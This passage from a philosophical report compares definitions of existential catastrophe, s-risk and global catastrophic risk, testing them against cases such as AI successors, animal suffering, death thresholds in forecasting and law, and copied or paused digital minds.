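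People can also expect succession without wanting it. The AI researcher Richard Sutton's argument is partly a forecast. According to *The Bitter Lesson and the Era of Experience*, a summary of an interview with him, Sutton argues that humanity has no unified way to stop AI development, that people will eventually understand intelligence and probably build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent systems will gain influence over time. This forecast could come true even if nobody should welcome the successors, but Sutton doesn't regard succession as only a disaster.

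Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the label “AI successionism” hides a larger group. Successionists want new machines to displace us, while other people want humans to turn themselves into something posthuman, perhaps by uploading their minds. Torres expects biological humans to disappear either way, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want their resources. This is partly a prediction about what posthumans would do, and some of the people Torres criticises haven't said that biological humans should die out. Torres accepts that someone could, in theory, want posthumans to exist alongside us, but thinks coexistence wouldn't last.

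The distinction helps to explain an exchange in an interview with the investor Peter Thiel. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts that Thiel hesitated when asked whether he "would prefer the human race to endure". He said that the question contained many others, then answered yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. This position could be consistent on Bostrom's definition, but on Finneron-Burns's its consistency depends on how much of the human body is left.

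A definition that requires biological humans won't rule out handing control to AI, since nobody has to die and many people may flourish. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes people in San Francisco who see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes, and quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects it but doesn't prefer it. Someone who objects to such a future needs to appeal to self-government.

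### Catastrophe for humanity, wrong to people

Finneron-Burns also says that her view makes a future of intelligent machines without humans no better than extinction. Her definition doesn't establish this, because it only classifies both outcomes as extinctions, and one extinction can be worse than another.

Whether anybody has been wronged is also a separate question. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers it under contractualism, which roughly holds that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. She examines four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people to suffer or die, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two, which are harms to existing people, can make extinction wrong on this view.

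So the two questions can have opposite answers:

| What happens | Existential catastrophe on Bostrom's 2013 definition? | Extinction of humanity for Finneron-Burns? | Wrong to people alive at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines kill everyone, then flourish | Not if their future is good enough | Yes | Yes |
| People freely stop having children, and flourishing machines carry on | Not if their future is good enough | Yes | Not if nobody suffers from it |
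| People freely stop having children, and nothing replaces them | Yes, if premature | Yes | Not if nobody suffers from it |

The last column uses the contractualist test, and other moral theories might add wrongs to it. The word "freely" matters because people would have a complaint if a government pressured them into having no children, or if they spent their last decades in despair, even though nobody killed them.

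The first row doesn't excuse mass murder, though it can sound as if it does. Murdering a homeowner is no less wrong if the house then passes to a happy family.

Public arguments about succession often treat the two questions as one. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Sutton as saying that biological extinction is "not the point", because our understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans". In the same article, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio replies that people with such views are "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime. Sutton is describing what would survive, while Bengio is objecting to a gamble with people's lives that they haven't agreed to take.

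Slashdot's *AI's ‘Cheerful Apocalyptics’* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay whose writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton began his reply by saying he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". A person could agree with him about DNA and still object to AIs wiping out humanity.

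## Definitions that name sentient beings

Finneron-Burns's definition requires human bodies. Greaves also starts from humans, with the simplest definition available, on which an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. She ends up requiring intelligence and sentience instead of membership in that species.

This covers too much, because humanity has to end eventually, so Greaves adds "premature". It also covers harmless changes, such as our descendants evolving into a new species. Greaves doesn't require the next dominant species to descend from us. If a competitor that mutated without our help took our place, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the newcomers were intelligent and sentient. Raccoons that became intelligent while people were still around could therefore qualify as successors, although Ord's definition would exclude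 them. If they became intelligent only millions of years after the last human died, we would have to ask, as with Bostrom's wording, whether intelligent life had gone extinct and come back.

Greaves next considers "intelligent and sentient life on Earth", but changes "on Earth" to "Earth-originating" because people living comfortably on other planets would not be extinct if the Earth were empty. Without any reference to Earth, unrelated aliens would count as survivors. Greaves says that "the absolute value loss" matters, not the proportion lost "in some grand cosmic sense", so the loss is just as large however much value exists elsewhere.

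This is convincing for aliens who would live the same lives whatever happened to us, but less so for aliens who would settle the Earth only because we had gone. Their happiness would make up for some of the loss, but the definition would still exclude them.

The resulting definition refers to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The table shows how each word affects whether the definition applies when the last human dies and something else survives. The right-hand column drops "intelligent", a change Greaves does not propose.

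| Survivors | Does Earth-originating intelligent life survive? | Does Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life survive? | Does Earth-originating sentient life survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious machines as capable as we are | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capable machines that feel nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Cows, mice and fish | No | No | Yes |
| Emulated mice | No | No | Yes |
| Unrelated aliens | No | No | No |

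Bostrom's wording allows the unconscious successors to count as surviving intelligent life, but Greaves's excludes them by requiring sentience. Greaves also requires intelligence, so cows still don't count. If every elephant died and people survived, nothing covered by Greaves's definition would have gone extinct. Greaves adds that this does not belittle conservation.

### Unfeeling machines and happy mice

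In note 2, Greaves gives the example of unfeeling AI that replaces humanity and then creates many happy beings. This is a counterexample to the idea that successors must be both intelligent and sentient, because we more fundamentally want many beings with high welfare to exist throughout the long future.

Suppose the only beings left are intelligent machines that feel nothing and mice, which feel a great deal but will never do science. Intelligent, sentient life would then be extinct, because no remaining being would be both intelligent and sentient, even though the future might be excellent.

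Applying the phrase to all surviving life taken together, some of it intelligent and some of it sentient, might avoid this result, but a planet of unfeeling machines and a few rabbits would then qualify too. Hardly anyone would call that an equally good replacement for humanity. The problem arises because intelligence matters here mostly for what it can bring about. A definition based on expected value avoids it by counting the happiness of the mice directly.

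### How much suffering makes an s-risk?

In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor object that Bostrom's 2002 definition groups suffering risks, or s-risks, with extinction. They define s-risks as risks of events that would cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", judging significance against the future suffering that we should expect and can influence. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) quotes this definition but also gives another, which requires suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far".

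Althaus and Gloor's threshold is relative to the suffering we expect in the future, while Baumann's is relative to all past suffering, so an event can meet one and not the other. Let all past suffering be 1 unit. If we expect the future to contain a million units, an event that adds 100 meets Baumann's threshold but probably not Althaus and Gloor's, because it increases what we expected by only one part in ten thousand. If we expect the future to contain only 0.01 units, an event that adds 0.1 clearly falls short of Baumann's threshold, because it adds only a tenth of past suffering. But it adds ten times what we expected, which looks significant on Althaus and Gloor's explanation, though perhaps not "cosmically" so.

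Baumann's threshold is very high because past suffering includes that of animals. O'Brien (2024), in *The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism*, uses a deliberately low estimate that ten trillion wild animals die each year after one minute of net suffering each. That comes to about 19 million years of suffering annually (the paper miscalculates this slightly, as 18.2 million). Sentient animals have existed for around half a billion years, so at this rate they have suffered for about 10¹⁶ years. If a hundred billion humans had each suffered continuously for fifty years, the total would be 5 × 10¹² years, about a two-thousandth as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares s-risks with the suffering in *human* history, which is a much lower threshold.

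Rozas (2023), in a review of Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst*, objects that such a definition excludes factory farming. O'Brien estimates that the animals people exploit for food endure about 16 billion years of suffering each year. But farming would have to continue at that rate for about 600,000 years to match the low estimate of past suffering among wild animals. Rozas would rather define s-risks as scenarios that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering", but a single famine could meet that standard.

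Rozas also objects to adding up suffering at all. If 10³⁵ people had wonderful lives except for five minutes of very mild discomfort each, their discomfort would total about 10³⁰ years. Even if it were only a billionth as bad as being eaten alive, it would be equivalent to 10²¹ years of being eaten alive, a hundred thousand times the estimate for the past. A future of wonderful lives would then count as a serious s-risk.

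Judging a future by its average welfare would avoid this, but it would also hide immense suffering. Althaus and Gloor give the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. That is more than a million billion unhappy beings for every person alive today, but the average would barely change because they make up only one in ten billion of that future's population. Rozas mentions counting the lives that contain more bad than good, which would include these unhappy beings and leave out the mild discomfort, but warns that every option has unwelcome implications.

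### No holder, and no loss if everything ends

Neither s-risk definition specifies whose suffering counts. A person, a hen or a program counts if it can suffer, whether or not it is intelligent or comes from Earth. In this report's terms, the definitions have beneficiaries but no holder of the potential.

The exploited minds are therefore an s-risk if there are enough of them and their suffering is bad enough. How happy the humans are makes no difference, because the definition doesn't offset suffering against happiness. The suffering doesn't have to be permanent either, so the crime of Greaves's sadist, which leaves no lasting damage, would also qualify. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental s-risks, which are side effects of some large project, from those that agents intend and those that arise naturally. The suffering of the exploited minds would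 usually be incidental. Baumann's introduction to s-risks (2017) makes the same point about factory farming, which people maintain because they want cheap meat, not because they want animals to suffer.

The conscious successors are not an s-risk, because they flourish. Even if every human spent a year in agony before dying, this would add 8 billion years of suffering, less than a millionth of the estimate for past animals. The unconscious successors aren't an s-risk either, because they can't suffer. Losing nearly all the animals might even reduce future suffering.

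The s-risk definitions do not cover the loss of good things. If all life ended painlessly tonight, nobody would suffer again, so there would be no s-risk. Baumann accepts this and lists an empty universe as an existential risk but not an s-risk. "Suffering subroutines", useful pieces of software that happen to feel pain, are an s-risk but not an existential risk, because a civilisation could run them and still achieve everything it wanted. Uncontrolled AI belongs in both categories.

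Baumann notes that this sorting depends on what "potential" means. If the only potential worth having is a future without severe suffering, every s-risk is also an existential risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise calls s-risks a special class of existential risks. But by such a strict definition of potential, Althaus and Gloor's 10²⁵ unhappy beings would ruin a future with ten billion times as many happy ones, and most people who use the word probably mean something less strict.

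Althaus and Gloor don't recommend extinction. They compare preventing it to buying lottery tickets for possible futures, some wonderful and some dreadful. Whether preventing it is worthwhile depends on how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Suppose we expect a thousand units of happiness for each unit of suffering. Someone who thinks a hundred units of happiness can make up for one of suffering will want humanity to survive, while someone who requires ten thousand will expect survival to do more harm than good. Althaus and Gloor recommend that even people who hold the second view work with those who want to prevent extinction, and concentrate on making the future less bad.

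### Counting animals in the long-term future

*The Case for Animal-Inclusive Longtermism* takes a standard argument for longtermism and applies it to animals. The argument has four premises:

1. A good or bad experience matters just as much whenever it happens.
2. The future could be astronomically large, both in how long it lasts and in how many individuals live in it.
3. We ought to help others effectively when the cost to us isn't too high.
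4. We can do things now that have a significant chance of making the long-term future better or worse.

The conclusion is that we ought to do whatever we can reasonably expect to improve the long-term future, when it is more effective than the short-term alternatives. None of the premises mentions humans. O'Brien thinks the first premise may apply even more strongly to animals, because some of our duties to people depend on relationships that weaken over time, while our duties to animals probably never depended on relationships.

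O'Brien supports the second premise by noting that at least 10¹³ vertebrates are alive now, compared with about 8 billion humans. Vertebrate numbers may collapse, but the expected number would be small only if we were extremely confident of a collapse. Even a 1% chance that 10¹³ survive gives an expected 10¹¹, about twelve times the present human population.

A stronger objection is that people may settle other planets without taking animals along, and humans or digital minds could then vastly outnumber animals. Browning and Veit admit they have no simple reply. They suggest that early settlers might farm animals for protein or create whole ecosystems, where a few animals would soon multiply into a great many.

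O'Brien supports the fourth premise by arguing that we can affect whether wild animals spread. People might send microbes on spacecraft, accidentally or deliberately, to a planet where sentient animals later evolve. If animals there suffered at the rate in the low estimate for a billion years, the total would be 1.9 × 10¹⁶ years of suffering. Reducing the chance of this by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent an expected 19 trillion years of suffering, more than farming causes in a thousand years.

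This calculation assumes that most wild animals have bad lives. Browning and Veit doubt that suffering outweighs good experiences in the wild. If they are right, spreading animals could be one of the best things we ever do. Including animals in the value of the future therefore increases how much is at stake but does not determine which outcomes we should prefer.

### Who would do the steering?

The philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that, if we care about the long term, helping people is more important than helping farm animals, because people go on to help others. Relieving a cow's pain makes the cow feel better but does nothing further for the future. O'Brien replies that this is true of pain relief but not of abolishing factory farming, which would spare animals for as long as the abolition lasted.

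O'Brien nevertheless agrees that animals can't look after their own future. Predation, hunger and producing thousands of young, nearly all of which die, are features of how animals evolve, and only humans have any prospect of changing them. Human extinction could also free up land for more wild animals. O'Brien therefore recommends, among other things, reducing existential risk *to humanity* for the animals' sake.

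In an online comment on O'Brien's paper, Ord wrote that animals "matter a great deal" and that he didn't know whether most of the value we create will be in human lives, animal lives or something else. He thinks the case for protecting humanity is strongest when we consider humans as moral agents, which is also why he names humanity in his definition. O'Brien's argument fits that definition easily, because it makes animals very important beneficiaries of the potential that humans hold.

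Browning and Veit are warier of the idea that we should help humans first because humans will then help animals. They think it may be correct, but only a calculation that includes animals could show this, and we should be suspicious of conclusions that suit us. The calculation might instead favor putting animals first. If dogs can feel as much pleasure as humans and are much easier to please, we would have a reason to plan for more dogs and fewer people.

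Assuming that our descendants will be kinder is also risky. *Animals and Longtermism* points out that such moral progress probably depends on people promoting concern for animals, so if we stop worrying about animals because we expect progress, we make it less likely. Browning and Veit add that a society that permanently ignores animals may find it harder to take digital minds seriously.

### A definition for all sentient life

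The arguments for including animals have mostly been about what longtermists should value, not whose extinction counts. Sivula (2025), in *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, goes further than O'Brien and proposes that longtermists consider ecosystems and all forms of life, but this too is a proposal about longtermism. Some recent work on AI keeps humanity as the subject of existential risk or even narrows the concept. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that the term should primarily mean the risk of humanity's extinction, because writers use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* mentions that other successors might continue civilisation, but keeps humanity as its subject.

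Dropping "intelligent" from Greaves's phrase would define an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating sentient life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its prospects. This definition would include animals among those whose prospects could be lost.

If a definition names sentient beings instead of humans, far fewer events would count as extinction. If a virus killed every human and the fish survived, sentient life would still exist, as it has through several mass extinctions. The virus could be an existential catastrophe only because the survivors had lost their prospects, and the main reason to think they had would be that no humans were left to help them. The definition would therefore still depend on what humans can do.

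These definitions also cover the loss of animals less fully than they seem to. If nearly all animals die but humans and a few other animals survive, sentient life isn't extinct, just as humanity isn't extinct after Parfit's imagined war that kills 99% of people. The prospects of sentient life then depend on whether the survivors can multiply, which fish and mice do quickly.

How often a definition about humans and one about sentient beings would give different results depends on what causes the catastrophe. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* criticizes writers for often treating a risk to humans and a risk to sentient life as the same thing. In *Poll*, a 2025 online debate about whether the next existential catastrophe would end all animal sentience, Michael Dickens guessed that there was about a 90% chance that AI would cause the catastrophe, and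 about an 80% chance that an AI that killed all humans would also kill all sentient animals. If his guesses are right, the wording usually makes no difference for an extinction caused by AI, but it would matter far more for a virus that infects only people.

### Finding out who can feel

We can tell whether machines are intelligent by watching what they do. Machines that run laboratories and teach one another what they discover would meet Bostrom's test for intelligent life. Greaves's wording also requires that they feel something, and Baumann points out that we have no reliable way to detect this, especially in systems very different from human brains. If humanity handed the Earth over to machines, an observer could study them for a century and still might not know whether, under Greaves's wording, an extinction had taken place.

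If we wrongly decide that machines are conscious, we might let ourselves die out and leave a world where nobody feels anything. If we wrongly decide that they aren't, we might keep trillions of them in misery without recognizing it as an s-risk.

The same uncertainty applies to animals. *Animals and Longtermism* estimates that each year people kill more than 80 billion vertebrates that live on land, two trillion that live in water, and perhaps as many as several tens of trillions of invertebrates that can feel. Including shrimps and insects could therefore raise the number of victims more than tenfold. We would also need to compare how much animals of different species feel, which Browning and Veit want longtermists to make a research priority.

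Using expected value, we can give some weight to a machine with a 10% chance of sentience when deciding how to act. But we can't use it to determine whether sentient life has survived.

### When people do well and animals don't

Suppose people turn a barren planet into a second Earth, with forests, oceans and wild animals. A billion people live there happily for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁸ years of human life. On O'Brien's low estimate, the animals suffer for a total of 1.9 × 10¹⁶ years, or about one year for every fifty years of human life. O'Brien's higher estimate, with a quadrillion animal deaths a year, gives nearly two years of suffering for each year of human life.

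Someone who thinks one year of such suffering outweighs a hundred good years will consider the new planet a loss on either estimate. If people settled a hundred planets like this, the suffering would be about two hundred times the low estimate of all past wild-animal suffering, and Baumann's definition would probably count it as an s-risk. Yet no human would have been harmed, and a disaster confined to one planet could no longer make humanity extinct.

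People who give animals a lot of weight can accept this result, since they think the settlers are doing something terrible. But calling the settlement an *existential* catastrophe would still be confusing. Greaves has some sympathy with people who dislike applying that word to cases that aren't obviously about the existence of anything, and here there are more humans and animals than before. Keeping "s-risk" as a separate term, as Althaus and Gloor do, lets us say that the settlement is a triumph for humanity even though it is disastrous for the animals.

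## What thresholds based on human deaths count and leave out

Most definitions of global catastrophic risk don't mention anyone's potential. Many count human deaths instead, so a being matters under them only if its death would be counted. These definitions are far easier to apply than one that depends on who is sentient or how good the future would have been, but they leave out a great deal, including some of the worst things that could happen to humans.

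### Ten million, a tenth or a quarter

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) say in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that the term "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition. They use it loosely, for a risk of "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". A major earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage falls short. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion qualifies, even if it spares some region entirely. Bostrom and Cirkovic leave the range in between vague and see no need yet for a precise cut-off. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, nevertheless gives their definition as a cut-off of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages.

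*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) sets a much higher threshold, covering events or processes that would kill about a tenth of the world's population or have a comparable impact. ScienceAlert points out that the Black Death, which killed around 20% of people, qualifies, but the 1918 flu, which killed 3–5%, does not. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past catastrophes includes the 1918 flu, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, none of which killed close to a tenth of the people then alive.

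*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran in 2022. Experts and "superforecasters" (people with good records on short-range questions) spent months estimating the chances of various disasters. A post by the institute and Rose Hadshar defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. Under this definition of extinction, a few thousand people could still be alive.

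Luke Kemp and colleagues set a still higher threshold in *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 article on the worst possible effects of climate change. They reserve "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, within years or decades. If the population loss is 10% instead, they call it a "global decimation risk".

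Other definitions of global catastrophic risk set no minimum number of deaths. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in 2022 as part of a defence bill, requires only that events be serious enough to harm or set back civilisation worldwide. The Act defines existential risk by human extinction alone. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy has used "global catastrophic risk" for anything that could worsen humanity's very long-term trajectory, from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction.

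| Definition | What has to happen | Deaths needed with 8.3 billion people alive |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | "10 million fatalities or 10 trillion dollars worth of economic loss" clearly qualifies | 10 million, or none if the money is lost |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Deaths of "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact" | About 830 million, or none if the impact is comparable |
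| Forecasting tournament, catastrophe | ">10% of humans die within 5 years" | More than 830 million |
| Forecasting tournament, extinction | "human population <5,000" | Nearly everyone, unless births stop |
| *Climate Endgame*, decimation | Loss of at least 10% of people, and severe disruption of critical systems | 830 million |
| *Climate Endgame*, global catastrophe | Loss of 25% of people, and severe disruption of critical systems | About 2.1 billion |
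| US Act of 2022 | Events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" | No number |
| Open Philanthropy | A change for the worse in "the very long-term trajectory of humanity" | No number |

Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure of ten million deaths is now 0.12% of the population, and a tenth of the population is more than eighty times as many people. The conjunctions in the definitions matter as much as the numbers. Because the first two definitions use "or", they include disasters that kill nobody. *Climate Endgame* uses "and", so its definition, taken literally, would not count a disease as a global catastrophe if it killed 30% of people while farms and power stations kept running.

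Recent AI laws use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies it to the risk that one of the most powerful AI models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act originally set the number at 100 people, but amendments have brought it largely into line with California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws determine what AI companies must plan for and report, which explains why California's threshold of 50 is so far below Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 million. California's threshold also counts serious injury, which none of the numerical thresholds in the table does.

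### Which deaths?

About 62 million people die every year, so every two months, deaths from all causes would pass a 10-million threshold. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) found a similar problem while trying to allow for catastrophes it had not thought of. One member noticed that a threshold of a million deaths a year includes roughly the ten leading causes of death, all of them diseases. A death threshold must therefore also require that the deaths have a common cause, and that this cause is an event rather than a constant part of life.

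The condition is harder to apply than it looks. Bostrom and Cirkovic say the length of their list of past catastrophes depends on how one divides up "various misfortunes and chronic conditions". Ageing, which kills more people than any war, appears on their diagram of risks with a question mark. Torres thinks ageing fits badly on the diagram because it threatens everyone alive but not the human lineage.

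A time limit helps only a little. Ordinary causes kill about 310 million people in five years, or 3.7% of the population. If the tournament's threshold included every death, ordinary deaths alone would make up more than a third of the required 10%.

### What the thresholds miss

Suppose an engineered virus leaves a billion people in constant pain for the rest of their lives but kills none of them. This harm would not count toward the tournament's thresholds or those in *Climate Endgame*. Bostrom and Cirkovic's money clause would probably cover it, because if each victim earned $1,000 less a year for ten years, the loss would be $10 trillion. But because that clause measures lost income, it would miss the same pain in people who went on working or had never earned anything.

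The "comparable impact" clause might do better, if we knew how to compare suffering with death. Health economists do it by giving each condition a weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for a state as bad as death. If the pain has a weight of 0.2 and the victims live for another forty years, they lose 8 billion years of healthy life. That equals 200 million deaths among people who each had forty years left, which is twenty times Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure but only a quarter of the number needed to reach a tenth of the population. With a weight of 0.9, the equivalent is 900 million deaths, and the virus passes both thresholds. So the clause can include suffering, but only once someone has decided how bad it is.

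Now suppose the virus's only effect is to make everyone sterile, so nobody dies any earlier than before. The tournament's extinction cut-off would eventually be met, because it is based on the number of people alive, but the population would fall below 5,000 only about a century after the last birth. If the virus struck in 2030, the correct answer to a question about extinction by 2100 would still be no, because hundreds of millions of old people would be alive.

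*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes another of the tournament's questions, about whether an engineered pathogen will kill, within five years, "more than 1% of humans alive at the beginning of the period". The last few words usefully fix the population from which the percentage is taken, but they also exclude any baby who is born during the outbreak and dies in it, and everybody who would have been born afterwards. Those who would have been born afterwards make up nearly all of the difference between Parfit's 99% and 100% wars.

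*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* shows how much this can matter. It concerns the fear, around the turn of the century, that a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. Its list of what would go includes six billion people, all other species, the record of how life evolved, almost all trace of human culture, and the future generations who would never exist. It then measures the seriousness of the risk by the expected number of human deaths:

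expected deaths = probability of catastrophe × 6 billion

The probability has to be far below one in six billion for the expected number of deaths to be negligible. One published upper bound, one in fifty million over ten years, allowed for as many as 120 expected deaths. If we replace the six billion with Bostrom's smallest estimate of future lives, 10¹⁶, the expected loss at that probability is 200 million lives. Neither figure includes other species. The narrow count was still enough for the purpose at hand, because few people would accept even 120 deaths for the sake of a physics experiment.

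A threshold based on deaths can leave out a permanent loss of freedom, since a world dictatorship might come to power without killing anyone. Bostrom and Cirkovic name worldwide tyranny as a possible global catastrophe, and they give permanent, extreme slavery and mind control as examples of states worse than death. But it is hard to say how many deaths a bloodless dictatorship would have to be "comparable" to.

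Some forecasters in the tournament argued that AI would have little incentive to track down and kill the millions of people who live in very remote places. This is a good reason to give extinction a low probability, but it doesn't show that those people would have any say in what happened afterwards. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median expert at 6%, while Ord puts the chance of an *existential catastrophe* by 2120 at about one in six. The institute and Hadshar warn that these figures aren't directly comparable, since Ord's definition is strictly broader and his period is longer.

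If a disease killed nearly all the world's wild birds and mammals but people survived, none of the numerical thresholds in the table would count the animals' deaths. They would count only human deaths, such as those from any resulting famine. Bostrom and Cirkovic come closest to including animals. In 2002, Bostrom measured the scope of a risk by the number of people it threatened, and in 2008 he and Cirkovic added "other morally relevant beings". But on the same pages they define a global catastrophe by damage to *human* well-being, and "global" scope by the share of the human population affected, so the addition doesn't change what qualifies as a global catastrophe.

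Deleting a hundred billion conscious digital minds, or keeping them in misery, also adds nothing to a count of dead humans. The money clause might cover the deletion. If companies owned the minds and replacing each one cost $100, the owners would lose $10 trillion, but if they had cheap backups, they would lose almost nothing. The clause values the minds, like cattle, at what they are worth to somebody else. This gives a perverse result when the minds are exploited. Their misery costs the owners nothing and may even make the owners richer, while freeing them could cost the owners $10 trillion and so count as a global catastrophe.

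### Ten million deaths an hour

If the last two omissions are fixed only by changing "people" to "sentient beings", the thresholds that made sense for humans no longer make sense.

People slaughter about 85 billion land animals a year, according to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and most of them are chickens. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the calculation is:

85 billion ÷ 8,760 ≈ 9.7 million deaths an hour

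Farming would therefore pass the 10 million mark every 62 minutes. If we add the two trillion aquatic vertebrates that *Animals and Longtermism* estimates people kill each year, it would take less than three minutes.

A threshold that farming passes every hour can't be used to tell a new disaster from normal conditions. Some people would still accept that farming is a global catastrophe that never stops, and they may be right.

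Requiring a distinct event doesn't solve the problem. In November 2020 the Danish government told farmers to kill all of the country's mink, about 15 million, because a mutated coronavirus was spreading among them. The cull was one event with one cause, and its death toll was higher than the 10 million people killed in Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a pandemic. Hardly anyone who believes animals matter would put the cull in the same class as the First World War.

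Giving animal deaths less weight than human deaths doesn't solve the problem, because whether farming counts as a yearly global catastrophe then depends on the weight, which nobody knows how to measure. If the death of a chicken or any other farmed land animal counts for a thousandth of a human death, farming causes the equivalent of 85 million human deaths a year and passes the threshold about every six weeks. At a ten-thousandth, it takes fourteen months.

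Another option is to count only deaths above the usual rate, as statisticians do when they estimate how many people a pandemic killed. This works for humans because most of the usual deaths are from disease and old age. For chickens, the usual deaths are from slaughter, so a decade of farming at today's level would add nothing to the count, although opening many more farms would. People who think that killing 85 billion animals a year is acceptable may be satisfied with that baseline, but others will object that it assumes the killing is acceptable.

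Thresholds that use a percentage fail in the opposite direction. Imagine that 100 billion digital minds join 8.3 billion humans in the counted population, and then every human dies:

8.3 ÷ (8.3 + 100) ≈ 7.7%

If digital minds counted toward the population and made up more than 90% of it, human extinction would fall below a 10% threshold. If the digital minds flourish, as in the case of the conscious successors, someone might argue that human extinction isn't an existential catastrophe. It is much harder to argue that the deaths of 8.3 billion people aren't a global catastrophe, when a war that killed 830 million would have counted as one before the digital minds arrived.

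The effect starts at about 75 billion digital minds, when humans fall below a tenth of the total. Counting animals would produce it today, since humans are less than a thousandth of the population by O'Brien's minimum of 10¹³ living vertebrates.

A separate percentage for each group would prevent this. A global catastrophe could then mean the death of a tenth of all humans, a tenth of all digital minds, or a tenth of some group of animals. Human deaths would be counted separately, but someone has to define the groups. If every species is a group, the loss of an obscure beetle species becomes a global catastrophe. If all animals form one group, the deaths of every elephant and ape would barely change the percentage, because fish are so numerous. Digital minds might be grouped by product version, and a company that retired an old version would then eliminate an entire group.

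Time limits also fail for short-lived animals. Chickens raised for meat usually live about six weeks, so nearly all of those alive at the start of a five-year period are dead within two months, even if nothing unusual happens. The tournament's time limit is useful only because humans live much longer than five years.

### Copies, pauses and backups

We can count chickens, but it may be unclear how many digital minds there are and whether any of them has died.

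Suppose a company starts 10 million copies of a digital mind in the morning, has each one translate a document, and deletes them all in the evening, while the original keeps running. If each copy is a separate individual, the company has reached Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million deaths in one day. If a mind survives as long as an almost identical one exists, nobody has died, and deleting a hundred billion copies would cause no deaths either, as long as the company kept one.

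Neither answer works in every case. A copy that has run for a second hardly differs from the original, while one that has run by itself for ten years, with its own friends and opinions, is more like a twin than a spare. There is no obvious point in between at which deleting the copy becomes a death.

A pause is easier to understand but just as awkward to count. If a power cut stops a hundred billion digital minds for an hour and they all resume, it seems wrong to say that anybody died. If the power never comes back, the same event has killed them all. So whether a pause is a death depends on what happens later, which isn't true when a person's brain is destroyed. Common-law courts traditionally presume that someone is dead after seven years without news, and a count of digital minds would need a similar rule. Under a five-year limit, a mind stored for six years would be counted as dead a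 year before it resumed.

Backups make deaths even harder to count. Suppose a fire destroys the computers running 10 billion digital minds, and engineers restore each mind from a copy made ten years earlier. In total, the minds have lost 100 billion years of memories, and some no longer recognise their own children. The death toll could be 10 billion or zero, depending on whether a restored copy counts as the same mind. Most people would probably say that something terrible happened and that neither number describes it well.

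We might count lost years of life instead of deaths. The translators would then lose little if they were only going to run for an afternoon, and the power cut would count as a loss of one hour each. But we would need to estimate how long each mind would otherwise have run. Life tables provide this estimate for humans, because we age at similar rates. A program has no natural lifespan, so it might lose an hour or a billion years when deleted, depending on how long its owner had planned to run it. The owner could also reduce the counted loss by planning to delete it soon.

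If a 10% threshold counts humans and digital minds as one population, anyone who can copy minds can raise the number of deaths it requires. A company could run 75 billion idle copies of a conscious program, and then even the death of every human would not qualify as a global catastrophe. A rule against counting near-identical copies would prevent this, but it would need a measure of how different two minds must be to count separately.

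### Why count people anyway?

Counting human deaths doesn't raise these problems, because people can't be copied or paused, we have a fairly good idea of how many there are, and someone usually notices when one dies.

Human deaths can be hard to count. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million more deaths than usual in 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported about 5.4 million deaths from the disease. The pandemic had therefore passed 10 million deaths by the end of 2021 on the first figure but not on the second. People who disagreed about the toll still knew what they were trying to count. Better records would bring the two figures closer together, but they wouldn't settle whether a digital translator dies when it is deleted.

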